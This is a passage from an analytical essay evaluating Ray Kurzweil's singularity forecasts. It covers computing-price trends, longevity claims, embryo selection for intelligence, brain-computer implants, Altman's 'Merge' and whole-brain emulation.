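To turn the chart into dates, Kurzweil estimated the computing power of a brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used the rounder figure of 10¹⁶ and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020.

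Kurzweil accepted that hardware alone would not produce intelligence. Chalmers went further and called software the biggest bottleneck, which makes hardware trends a poor guide to when AI will arrive. Kurzweil proposed copying the brain's design. Scanner resolution was doubling every year, so he expected researchers to have working models of the whole brain in the 2020s. He predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges question a person and a machine by text and try to tell which is which.

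The 2045 date also comes from the price curve. Kurzweil projected that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, about as many as ten billion human brains perform. Spending a trillion dollars a year on computers would then add a billion times that capacity every year. He chose 2045 because that yearly addition is so large; his equations don't break down in that year. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006), he explained that by "singularity" he meant something like the event horizon around a black hole, which is hard to see past, rather than a point of infinity.

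The sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024), predicts that tiny devices will connect the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to extra layers of artificial neurons in the cloud. In his summary of the book, *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil adds that robots the size of red blood cells will reach the brain through its capillaries, without surgery. He says people will speak every language, picture shapes in eleven dimensions and choose their own appearance.

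Between the two books, he kept the dates for machines and moved the ones for people.

| Forecast | 2005 | 2024 and 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-level AI | 2029 | 2029 |
| Tiny robots begin to add to the brain's intelligence | 2020s | 2030s, or late 2030s |
| Size of the added intelligence | Billions of times the biological part, by the 2040s | A millionfold, by 2045 |
| Singularity | 2045 | 2045 |

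### The price curve is behind schedule

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, and concludes that the singularity is on schedule. But his 2001 formula implied an increase of about 220,000 times by 2023. His latest figure is half a trillion calculations per second for a dollar, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. That is a twentieth of his forecast for 2020, or about a thirteenth after adjusting for inflation.

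The doubling time has also stopped shrinking. It was a year in 2001, and the 2024 book gives it as about sixteen months. At that rate, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2029 and 10²⁶, the level on which Kurzweil based his 2045 date, in about 2073.

Others find even slower growth. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found the price of the cheapest hardware falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or a doubling of computing per dollar every three to five years. Ponce (2026), in *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago*, charts a roughly hundredfold gain for graphics chips between 2008 and 2023, or one doubling every 27 months. In *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a defender of Kurzweil's curve added a 2023 graphics card to the old chart and found the trend essentially unbroken. However, the chart covers so many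 powers of ten that a twentyfold shortfall barely shows on it.

Kurzweil can reasonably point out in his defence that better software has multiplied the gains from hardware, and that companies have built powerful AI by spending more, before computing got cheap. But if powerful AI can arrive before $1,000 buys as much computing power as a human brain has, the price of computing doesn't determine the date of the singularity either.

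### Milestones chosen with hindsight

Kurzweil claims that progress as a whole is accelerating, not only computing. A chart in his 2005 book covers milestones from the first living cells to the personal computer and plots how long ago each happened against the time until the next. Both scales run in powers of ten. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps between milestones shrink towards zero at about the present day.

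Critics objected that Kurzweil had picked the events with hindsight to fit the line. He answered with fifteen lists of milestones compiled by other people, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, which gave much the same result.

The other lists don't solve the problem, because everyone remembers more of the recent past. Suppose a historian lists nine events from 10 to 100 years ago, nine from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and nine from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. The average gaps between events are then 10, 100 and 1,000 years. These points would form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart even if the world had changed at a constant rate. A scholar who used the same method in 1400 would have found history speeding up towards 1400.

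Some of the acceleration is real. Life took billions of years to get from single cells to animals, and poor memory doesn't explain that. The bias is most serious for the last few thousand years, which matter most to a forecast for this century.

Progress in general also has no unit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. In 2024 he expected 175 years of progress in the next ten years, but a rate that doubles every decade gives at most 20. To reach 175, the rate would have to double about every nineteen months, which is close to the trend for computer prices. Nobody has shown that medicine, transport or housing improves that fast.

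### Modis and the knee in the curve

One of Kurzweil's lists came from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who drew the opposite conclusion from it. Modis argued that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential, and that an S-shaped logistic curve better describes real growth, such as that of world population. Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but Modis thought the whole chain of technologies does too.

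Data from the early part of an S-curve can't settle the question. Both quantities below start at 1 and at first double almost exactly once a year, but the second has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the two differ by about 3%, less than the error in most historical data. Kurzweil often says that we have reached the "knee" of the curve, where growth rises sharply, but an exponential has no knee. Where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph, so someone in 1950 could have found a knee too. According to Modis, a quantity at its apparent knee has only about a hundredfold growth left.

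Kurzweil replies that the physical limits of computing are too far away to matter this century. That is plausible, but progress in other fields could still face lower limits.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity is not near. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought a detailed understanding of the brain by 2045 was unlikely, because science would have to speed up enormously.

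Critics of Kurzweil's forecast called the obstacle a "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argue that the brain gets harder to understand as neuroscientists learn more, because closer study reveals more variation. They also argue that duplicating the brain's structure would not be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their point that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy doesn't explain how the parts work together in flight.

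In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying. His main argument was that the genome, which contains the instructions for building a brain, takes up only about 50 million bytes after compression. The brain's trillions of connections therefore can't each follow a separate design, and most of its structure must come from repeated patterns. The genome's size shows that the instructions are short, but a short program can produce behaviour that is very hard to understand.

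In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) gave a better answer by arguing that people can model a system without understanding it. Cannon had brain scans in mind, but the point applies even more to language models, whose makers did not have to explain the brain first. Kurzweil had partly foreseen this. He preferred reverse engineering the brain, but in his 2001 essay he also proposed training large neural networks and having them read the world's literature. He expected computers to read and understand documents by the 2010s.

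The complexity brake did not stop AI, but it remains a good objection to Kurzweil's forecast that humans will merge with machines, because adding artificial neurons to a living brain requires knowing what the existing ones are doing.

### The machine forecast in December 2026

When Kurzweil first published the 2029 date in 1999, few experts took it seriously. He says 80% of those at a Stanford conference on the forecast thought human-level AI would take at least a century. According to his 2024 book, a 2018 survey still gave a date of about 2060, and forecasters on the website Metaculus moved to 2029 only in 2022.

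In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person, and 36% of the time without those instructions. This fits Kurzweil's remark that, to pass, a machine would have to hide much of its ability, since instant answers to hard mathematical questions would give it away.

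In Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, three judges each spend two hours with every candidate, and the machine must fool at least two of them. Passing this test would be much stronger evidence of human-level intelligence than fooling judges during five minutes of small talk.

Hard problems test AI better than imitation does. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023, while experts in each field scored about 65%. OpenAI's o1 outscored the experts the following year, and by September 2026 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Kurzweil sets a higher standard, a machine that equals the best person in every field. In a podcast summarised in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he expected people to generally accept that AI had reached human level only by 2029. With three years left, the forecast looks good, and the experts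 who expected it to take a century look badly wrong.

### The end of ageing

Kurzweil told an audience at MIT in October 2025 that he expects people to reach "longevity escape velocity" by about 2032, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*. From then on, medical progress would add at least a year to remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. The people most careful about their health would get there first, and Kurzweil thinks they already regain as much as four months of life expectancy each year.

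An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Halving the risk at every age would give an 80-year-old the risk that a 72-year-old has now, and would add about eight years of life. To add a full year of life every year, medicine would have to cut death rates at every age by about 8% annually, indefinitely.

Progress has been much slower than that, and it is slowing further. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), S. Jay Olshansky, who studies ageing at the University of Illinois Chicago, and three colleagues examined life expectancy in the longest-lived populations and the United States from 1990 to 2019. They found that gains had fallen from about two and a half years per decade to about one and a half, or less than two months a year. They thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men would live to 100, unless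 somebody finds a way to slow ageing itself.

José Andrade and colleagues (2025) later reached a similar conclusion. Using several forecasting methods on 23 rich countries, they found that no generation born between 1939 and 2000 will live to 100 on average. Most of the slowdown in life expectancy gains came from the young, because so few children now die that there is little room for improvement. Kurzweil often cites the rise in life expectancy from 35 in 1800 to nearly 80 today, but much of that rise came from reducing child deaths and cannot be repeated.

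These studies don't refute Kurzweil outright, because they extrapolate from medicine that treats diseases one at a time, while he is counting on treatments for ageing that don't exist yet. His claim also covers only people who are careful about their health. But these people mainly start from a higher life expectancy, and he has offered no data showing that it rises by four months a year.

In March 2025 Kurzweil said that a new drug had cut his harmful cholesterol to very low levels and that an external artificial pancreas was controlling his diabetes. Both are impressive treatments for disease, but neither slows ageing.

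*Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (Nautilus, 2024) highlights the boldest claim in the 2024 book, that the first person who will live to 1,000 may already have been born. If ageing stopped and the yearly risk of death stayed at one in a thousand, about that of a young adult, 37% of people would reach 1,000. But the premise that ageing will stop is doubtful, and as of December 2026 nothing in the mortality figures supports it.

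### Why the machines got ahead

The main reason is generation time, which is months for AI models. A company with a drug against ageing has to wait years to learn whether people who take it live longer. As Kurzweil points out, Moderna found its Covid vaccine in two days with the help of AI. A faster computer could have saved at most those two days, because the trials took most of 2020 and regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later.

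Kurzweil expects simulated "digital trials" to replace trials on people, which would remove this delay. They could work well for some drugs, but researchers have to check a simulation against real patients before they can trust it. For ageing, the results they need take decades to appear. Early signs in blood or tissue might shorten the wait if they predict how long people live.

Biology has also produced more data than understanding. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by about 99.997%, and the AI system AlphaFold 2 has predicted the shapes of over 200 million proteins, whereas scientists had previously worked out only about 170,000. In response to the 2005 book, the neuroscientist David Linden argued that data might grow exponentially while insight grew only linearly. He also thought the gaps in brain tissue were too narrow for Kurzweil's robots to move through.

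Finally, a skill that one machine has learned can be copied to others. Kurzweil himself argued in 2001 that although his team had spent years teaching one computer to recognise speech, any other computer could then download the result in seconds. Enhancements to a human brain can't be copied this way. Present implants let a few paralysed patients control a computer, and each patient needs a separate operation.

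### Enhancement as the same event

Kurzweil defines the singularity and human enhancement as the same event. In the October 2024 interview, Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur and friend of his, asked why the singularity should take until 2045 if machines match every human by 2029. Kurzweil replied that machines with abilities beyond ours would be like having more people around, and that the singularity comes only when we expand our own intelligence.

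Kurzweil also says that smartphones already extend our minds. If that counts as merging, the merger is well under way and has no clear threshold. His stricter test, which nobody is close to meeting today, is that people will no longer be able to tell whether an idea came from the biological or the artificial part of their minds.

The order of events in Kurzweil's forecast makes the merger look more like a result of superhuman AI. In his 2024 book, he expects superhuman AI to help engineers design the link between brain and cloud, and he expects AI-led medicine to defeat ageing before that. If AI keeps improving but the link proves too difficult, by 2045 there could be minds far greater than ours and no enhanced people. Vinge would have called that a singularity, but it would not meet Kurzweil's definition.

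## Raising human intelligence by embryo selection and brain implants

Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to come before the link between brain and computer, but the link could come first. People who became clever enough might start an intelligence explosion themselves, or bring about a prediction horizon. Vinge thought in 1993 that improving people would be easier than building a mind from scratch. Companies now sell tests that rank embryos by predicted IQ, and others are trying out implants that connect the brain to a computer.

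### Polygenic scores and the best of ten embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and a laboratory can test a few cells from each before the parents choose one. Clinics have long used such tests to find extra chromosomes and diseases caused by a single gene. Intelligence is harder to predict because thousands of DNA variants affect it, each by a tiny amount. Geneticists estimate these effects by comparing the genomes and intelligence test results of large numbers of people. An embryo's polygenic score is the sum of the estimated effects of all the variants it carries.

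The accuracy of a score is usually stated as R², the share of the variation in IQ that it predicts. If R² were 1, the score would predict everyone's IQ exactly, and if it were 0, the score would be useless. The average gain from choosing the highest-scoring of n embryos is

gain = m × 15 × √(R²/2)

m is the average highest value in n random draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). For ten draws it is about 1.54. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. R² is divided by 2 because the embryos are siblings, and only about half of the genetic variation in a population lies between siblings.

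With ten embryos and R² = 0.05, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.025, or about 3.7 IQ points. With R² = 0.5, it is about 11.5 points.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain in IQ points, R² = 0.05 | Gain in IQ points, R² = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 24.3 |

The right-hand column reproduces the main table from *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014), which was published before anyone had a useful score for intelligence. Each additional embryo adds less to the gain, because it helps only if it beats the best of the others. Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain. A better score helps more, but R² has to quadruple to double the gain.

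These are averages, and an individual child can differ greatly from the prediction. If IQs within a family have a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, a child chosen from ten embryos using the weaker score would have about a 40% chance of a lower IQ than a sibling conceived without selection. Real gains would also be smaller than the formula gives, because many couples have fewer than ten usable embryos and the highest-scoring one may fail to implant.

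Ehud Karavani and colleagues reached a similar result in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). They simulated embryos from the genomes of real people and estimated that selection would add about 2.5 IQ points on average, or about 2.5 centimetres if the parents chose for height. They also studied large families with grown children, and in most of them the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

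### What the companies sell

Nucleus Genomics, an American company that advertises with the slogan "have your best baby", says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). Its model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, but Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) warns that this figure does not prove a real benefit.

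If 14.3 points separate the highest and lowest predictions, selecting the best embryo gains only about 7 points over the average one, which is what parents would expect without the test. By the formula, an average family would see a 14.3-point gap only if R² were about 0.19. With an R² of 0.05, the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos is about 7 points, half of what Nucleus projects.

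Whether a company's score is that good depends on how the company tested it. Scores developed on unrelated people can pick up social advantages as well as genetic ones, since some families and ethnic groups do better for non-genetic reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains why the proper test is whether the sibling with the higher score does better. Siblings share a home and ancestors, so those advantages cancel out. Parents also compare siblings when they choose between their own embryos.

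The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that even a perfect version of today's method would achieve little. He reports that an existing genetic score for IQ explains 4.9% of the variation in IQ. With the best possible score of this type, he calculates, choosing from ten embryos would add about 6 IQ points, or about ten months of schooling if the parents selected for education instead. The writer Gwern is more optimistic, assuming in *Embryo selection* that common DNA variants could explain at least a third of the variation in intelligence scores, which gives an upper bound of about 9 points.

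The three ceilings for ten embryos (6, 9 and 11.5 IQ points) come from different estimates of how well a genetic score could ever predict intelligence. More data on siblings should show which estimate is closest. Even the largest gain would not produce a mind beyond the human range. The couple only chooses among children they could have had anyway, so selection by itself hardly counts as enhancement in the transhumanist sense.

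The review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that professional societies have warned that polygenic scores are not ready for use on embryos. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, adds that scientists are divided. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, objects that Herasight and similar companies pressure parents to start their children competing before birth.

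### Selecting again and again in the laboratory

Much larger gains would require many rounds of selection. Shulman and Bostrom described a way to fit them into a few years:

1. Test a group of embryos and keep the ones with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn the cells into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine these to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the scores are high enough, then let one embryo develop into a child.

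Each round of embryo selection might take six months or less because the embryos don't have to grow into adults before the next round starts. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos in each round would raise IQ by at most 65 points after five rounds and 130 after ten. They expected the real gains to be lower because each round leaves less genetic variation to select from.

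The main obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Scientists have bred healthy mice from lab-grown eggs, but a human egg takes much longer to mature. The cells have to halve their number of chromosomes correctly and erase and rewrite the chemical marks that control which parent's copy of a gene is active. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University made egg-like cells from human skin cells, but most of the resulting embryos stopped growing within days and had abnormal chromosomes. Errors could also build up if the procedure were repeated ten times.

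Even if the cells were perfect, the polygenic score would become less accurate as selection went on. Many of the variants in the score have no effect themselves but sit close to ones that do, and every round reshuffles the DNA and breaks some of these links. There is also no living person with a predicted IQ 65 points above average against whom to check the prediction. The score might still predict IQ accurately at that level, or the combination of variants might cause illness. Researchers could find out only by raising children and waiting, which would bring back the delay that the laboratory rounds were supposed to avoid.

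### What brain implants could do in 2026

An implant could in principle enhance people who are already adults, while embryo selection requires waiting for a child to grow up. A brain-computer interface records the electrical activity of neurons, and software translates it into commands. Researchers began recording from monkeys' brains with single electrodes in the 1960s, and in 2006 the American research consortium BrainGate reported that people with paralysis had controlled a cursor and a prosthetic hand, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

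Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, gave its first implant to Noland Arbaugh in January 2024. Arbaugh had been paralysed from the neck down for eight years and used a stick in his mouth to operate a screen. Vance's LIFE magazine cover story, *The Merge*, describes how a robot sewed threads of electrodes into Arbaugh's motor cortex, which let him move a cursor by thinking about it. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and more than 30 by late that year.

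Neuralink then announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had let it start a pivotal trial, the kind on which a company bases an application for approval. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that the implant remains investigational, since permission for a trial is not approval. China moved faster with a different device, Neuracle Technology's NEO implant, which its regulator approved in March 2026 for adults with spinal cord injuries in the neck, according to Live in the Future.

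Some of the best results concern speech. A man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, has used an implant from the University of California, Davis, at home for two years. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that he speaks through it with 99% accuracy and works full time. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that its first participant, a woman in her 60s with a similar disease, had chosen her own words and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. In Neuralink's speech trial, software turns imagined speech into sound, but Myle notes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that peer-reviewed data are still to come.

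The table compares implants with ordinary ways of communicating. The word rates for speech and typing come from *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), and the rate of speech in bits comes from *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.

| Channel | Rate |
| --- | --- |
| Natural speech | 125–175 words a minute, about 39 bits a second |
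| Skilled typing | 40–80 words a minute |
| Typing with a BrainGate implant | 22 words a minute |
| Able-bodied person using a mouse | 8–10 bits a second |
| Best Neuralink users with a cursor | Just over 10 bits a second |
| Paradromics implant in sheep | Over 200 bits a second |

A few Neuralink participants can therefore move a cursor slightly faster than most people move a mouse. One of them, Nick, passed 10 bits a second in his first week. The implant restores a lost function remarkably well, and on this one task it arguably exceeds the normal range. But an able-bodied person who finds the mouse too slow can speak instead, and no implant in the table lets a person communicate faster than speech.

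Results in sheep seem to be an exception. Paradromics advertises 200 bits a second as 10 to 20 times what Neuralink and BrainGate have shown in people. A poster by Paradromics (2026) gives averages of 202 bits a second for one sheep and 230 for another. The company played sounds to the animals and measured how well software could identify the sounds from their brain activity. This is a fair test of the hardware, but the sheep were not trying to communicate.

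### Why more electrodes may not make anyone cleverer

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, separates three quantities that people tend to call bandwidth: how many signals an interface can record, how much software can decode from them, and how much the person means to express. The sheep test measures the second. A company can raise the first two by adding electrodes and improving its software while the third hardly changes.

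Jiang relies on a survey by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who found that people make the choices that matter to a task at only about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, playing games or memorising. Someone solving a Rubik's cube picks a few moves a second. Each move takes a lot of fine muscle control, but the solver doesn't have to decide on all of it. A faster link from the brain to the cube would not help the solver choose the next move. According to Scientific American, the senses take in about a billion bits a second, and Zheng and Meister think this contrast makes people falsely feel that their minds are very fast, which they call "the Musk illusion".

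Two other neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, objected that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which carries far more information. They may well be right, but research and invention depend mostly on deliberate thought. A more serious problem is that Zheng and Meister measured what people did with their hands and mouths. Jiang accepts that people might have a faster inner stream of ideas, and that only experiments can show how large it is.

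Skills are harder still to send into the brain. Jiang argues that copying a pianist's brain activity into somebody else would not produce a second pianist, because the pattern would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles and senses. Jiang leaves open the possibility that factual knowledge would be easier.

Even an interface with unlimited bandwidth would not necessarily raise intelligence. A mathematician who could send a finished proof to a computer in a second would save the time spent typing it but would still have to find the proof. To enhance a researcher, an implant would have to improve thinking itself, perhaps by adding memory that works as quickly as the person's own. Neuralink, Paradromics and UC Davis are not trying to do this with their implants, which already greatly benefit people who have lost movement or speech. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), from the Massachusetts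 Institute of Technology, likewise finds the case for combining AI with implants strongest in supervised medical care rather than in "speculative enhancement".

### "The Merge" and Merge Labs

In his December 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merging of people and machines between 2025 and 2075, but wrote that it had already begun. He thought people had stopped saying "singularity" partly because the word suggests a single moment, whereas phones and social media feeds were changing human thought gradually. He wrote that the merge could eventually involve electrodes in the brain, or that everyone might just become close friends with a chatbot.

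Altman's main argument was that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight, so people and AI would do better as one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and guessed that otherwise people would serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away.

The argument works only if merging gives people and machines the same interests, and a close connection doesn't guarantee that. Altman himself complained that he found it hard to resist the algorithms on his phone, which were designed to serve their makers' goals. A chip in his head could also serve someone else's goals. And if his broad definition of merging includes chatting to a program, more than a billion people have already merged without becoming a match for superhuman AI.

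Altman also expected the merge sooner than most people did, because hardware and the number of researchers were both growing exponentially and "double exponential functions get away from you fast". But multiplying two exponentials gives a faster exponential. If each doubles every two years, their product doubles every year and remains finite at every future date.

The software writer Alex Hudson replied within days in *We're not in the merge* (2017), rightly distinguishing the merge from the singularity. Hudson took the singularity, the older idea, to mean that machines would improve too quickly for anyone to predict the future. In Altman's version, human intelligence accelerates as well, which assumes that the machines will want to bring us with them.

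Altman later helped found Merge Labs to pursue the electrode version, or something like it. The company aims to connect the brain to AI at much higher bandwidth by combining biology, devices and AI. In January 2026, OpenAI joined a funding round of about $250 million ($252 million according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026)). The deal valued the company at roughly $850 million, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman*. The other founders include Mikhail Shapiro, a bioengineer known for using ultrasound to image and control living cells.

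Investors take the idea seriously enough to fund Merge Labs, but so far the company has a mission and no product. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up the company's research in neuroscience and engineering, and interpret the weak, noisy signals that an interface picks up. If so, better AI has to come first, and human enhancement would result from it.

Critics doubt that Altman's plans leave much of a place for people. The Nation (2026) contrasted his 2017 essay with his statement in May 2026 that OpenAI wants tools that "augment and elevate people" rather than replace them.

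### Twenty-five years against a few months

A child from an embryo selected in December 2026 will turn 25 in about 2052, seven years after Kurzweil's date for the singularity. That person could not start working on better ways to select embryos until then. AI companies release new models every few months. At one model every six months, they would go through 50 generations in those 25 years.

Suppose each AI generation were 10% better than the last at designing its successor, as in the constant series from Chalmers's argument. After fifty generations, that ability would be about 117 times what it was at the start. If those fifty generations fit into one human generation, embryo selection would have to achieve the same increase in a single round to keep up. The 10% is only an assumption, but AI would still be ahead if each of its generations brought a much smaller gain than a human generation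 did.

Iterated selection doesn't solve this, even though each round of selection might also take six months. Ten rounds would take about five years and could make the eventual child far more capable, but the feedback loop would close only when that child had grown up and done some research. The method increases the gain per generation but leaves the generation time at about 25 years or more. A feedback loop with a fixed minimum time per cycle can't make intelligence grow to infinity by a definite date, by reasoning that Ord has turned into a theorem.

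Implants have a shorter cycle, because surgeons can give an adult a new device and engineers can update its software between operations. The cycle is still much longer than AI's. Neuralink took eight years to reach its first patient and about ten to reach a pivotal trial, and each major change to the hardware needs new safety tests in people.

Machines will therefore almost certainly reach any intelligence explosion before enhanced people do, unless AI stalls for decades or governments stop its development. If machines do get there first, any human enhancement would come as a result of superhuman AI.

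### The case for enhancing people first

The best argument for raising human intelligence is that, even without a feedback loop, small improvements across many people can add up, and scientific progress depends heavily on a few very able people. A reader of Astral Codex Ten quoted a passage about a hypothetical safe drug that raises mental performance by 1%. No single user would notice much, but if all of the world's ten million scientists took it, the effect might be like gaining 100,000 scientists.

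Embryo selection would have a larger effect at the top of the range. About 14 people in 10,000 have an IQ above 145. If a whole generation gained 3.7 points, that number would rise to about 30, and with a gain of 11.5 points it would rise to about 128. The larger gain would produce a ninefold increase, in one generation, in people with the ability that unusual discoveries may require. But this assumes that every family uses IVF and selects for IQ, while only a small minority of births today involve IVF. If 5% of families did so, the larger gain would raise the number to about 19 instead of 128.

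Some people want to raise human intelligence before anyone builds a superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments should halt the race to superintelligence, and they see smarter humans as one way to solve the safety problem that present researchers can't. Enhanced people would at least start with human feelings and loyalties, which no one can promise of a new kind of mind. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* considers strict limits on AI unlikely and calls instead for a faster fusion of people and machines, so that humanity can keep control of the world.

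But cleverer people would not necessarily work on safety. Many of today's brightest researchers are building AI as fast as they can, and their enhanced successors might do the same.

The plan also depends on a halt to the development of superintelligence. If the enhanced researchers are to come from selected embryos, governments would have to maintain the halt until the 2050s. A treatment that raised the intelligence of adults could shorten the wait to the length of its trials. One proposal is to edit many genes in a living brain, but nobody has yet shown that this works in people.

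## Copying human brains into computers

Enhanced people would probably lose a race against machines because each new generation takes about 25 years to grow up. A copy of an adult would not have to grow up. If engineers could build a computer model detailed enough to behave as a particular brain would, they could duplicate a trained physicist like any other file. Transhumanists have wanted this technology, called whole-brain emulation or "uploading", mainly as a way to escape death. It could also bring about a singularity in the sense of accelerating change, and perhaps an intelligence explosion.

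Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the standard plan in *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a workshop in Oxford. They argued that engineers would need only an inventory of the brain's parts and connections, plus the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. A correct model would think even if nobody understood how. If this is right, the "complexity brake" that Kurzweil's critics described is a smaller obstacle to emulation than to brain implants.

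### Five steps from a brain to a running copy

1. Preserve the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically so that its fine structure survives, then cut it into extremely thin slices. The method works only on a dead brain.
2. Scan the slices. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, so most of the workshop thought that electron microscopes would have to resolve details of 5 nanometres in slices 50 nanometres thick.
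3. Trace the wiring. Software follows every fibre from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal to each other) and identifies the types of cell. People then correct its mistakes.
4. Build the model. Each neuron and synapse needs equations, and numbers to put into them, such as how strongly one cell excites another.
5. Run it. A computer updates the whole model many times a second and connects it to a simulated body and surroundings, which need only a tiny fraction of the computing power.

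The plan assumes that details below some level can be ignored. A programmer can emulate an old games console by reproducing what its chip does with ones and zeros, ignoring the electric currents. Turbulent water has no such level, because small eddies change large ones. If brains have no such level either, emulating them may be impossible.

Most workshop participants expected the right level to lie between the first and last rows of this table. The date ranges reflect a faster and a slower trend in computer prices.

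| Level of detail | Calculations per second for a human brain | When $1 million would buy them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons that fire or stay silent | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrical state of each small part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
| Chemistry inside the cells as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the middle level is enough. On the slower trend, this holds only for a buyer with a billion dollars, a budget that moves the date from 2068 to 2049. All these dates are for the computer hardware only.

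### From flies to a cubic millimetre of mouse

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented the first complete wiring map of an adult fly brain, covering 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in one female fruit fly. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male fly with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The map includes the nerve cord, which carries commands from the brain to the body.

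The largest map of mouse brain wiring covers about a cubic millimetre. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, first recorded about 76,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos. They then cut that piece of its brain into nearly 28,000 slices, which five electron microscopes photographed over about six months. The block contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, though people have checked only some of the neurons. In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick used almost exactly this goal, knowing the wiring of a cubic millimetre and the firing of all its neurons, as his example of something it was useless to ask for.

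The sizes below come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the web summary of a long review of the field.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) | Wiring map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm | About 300 | 0.002 | Complete |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | 0.04 | Complete |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 420–460 | About 1 mm³ |
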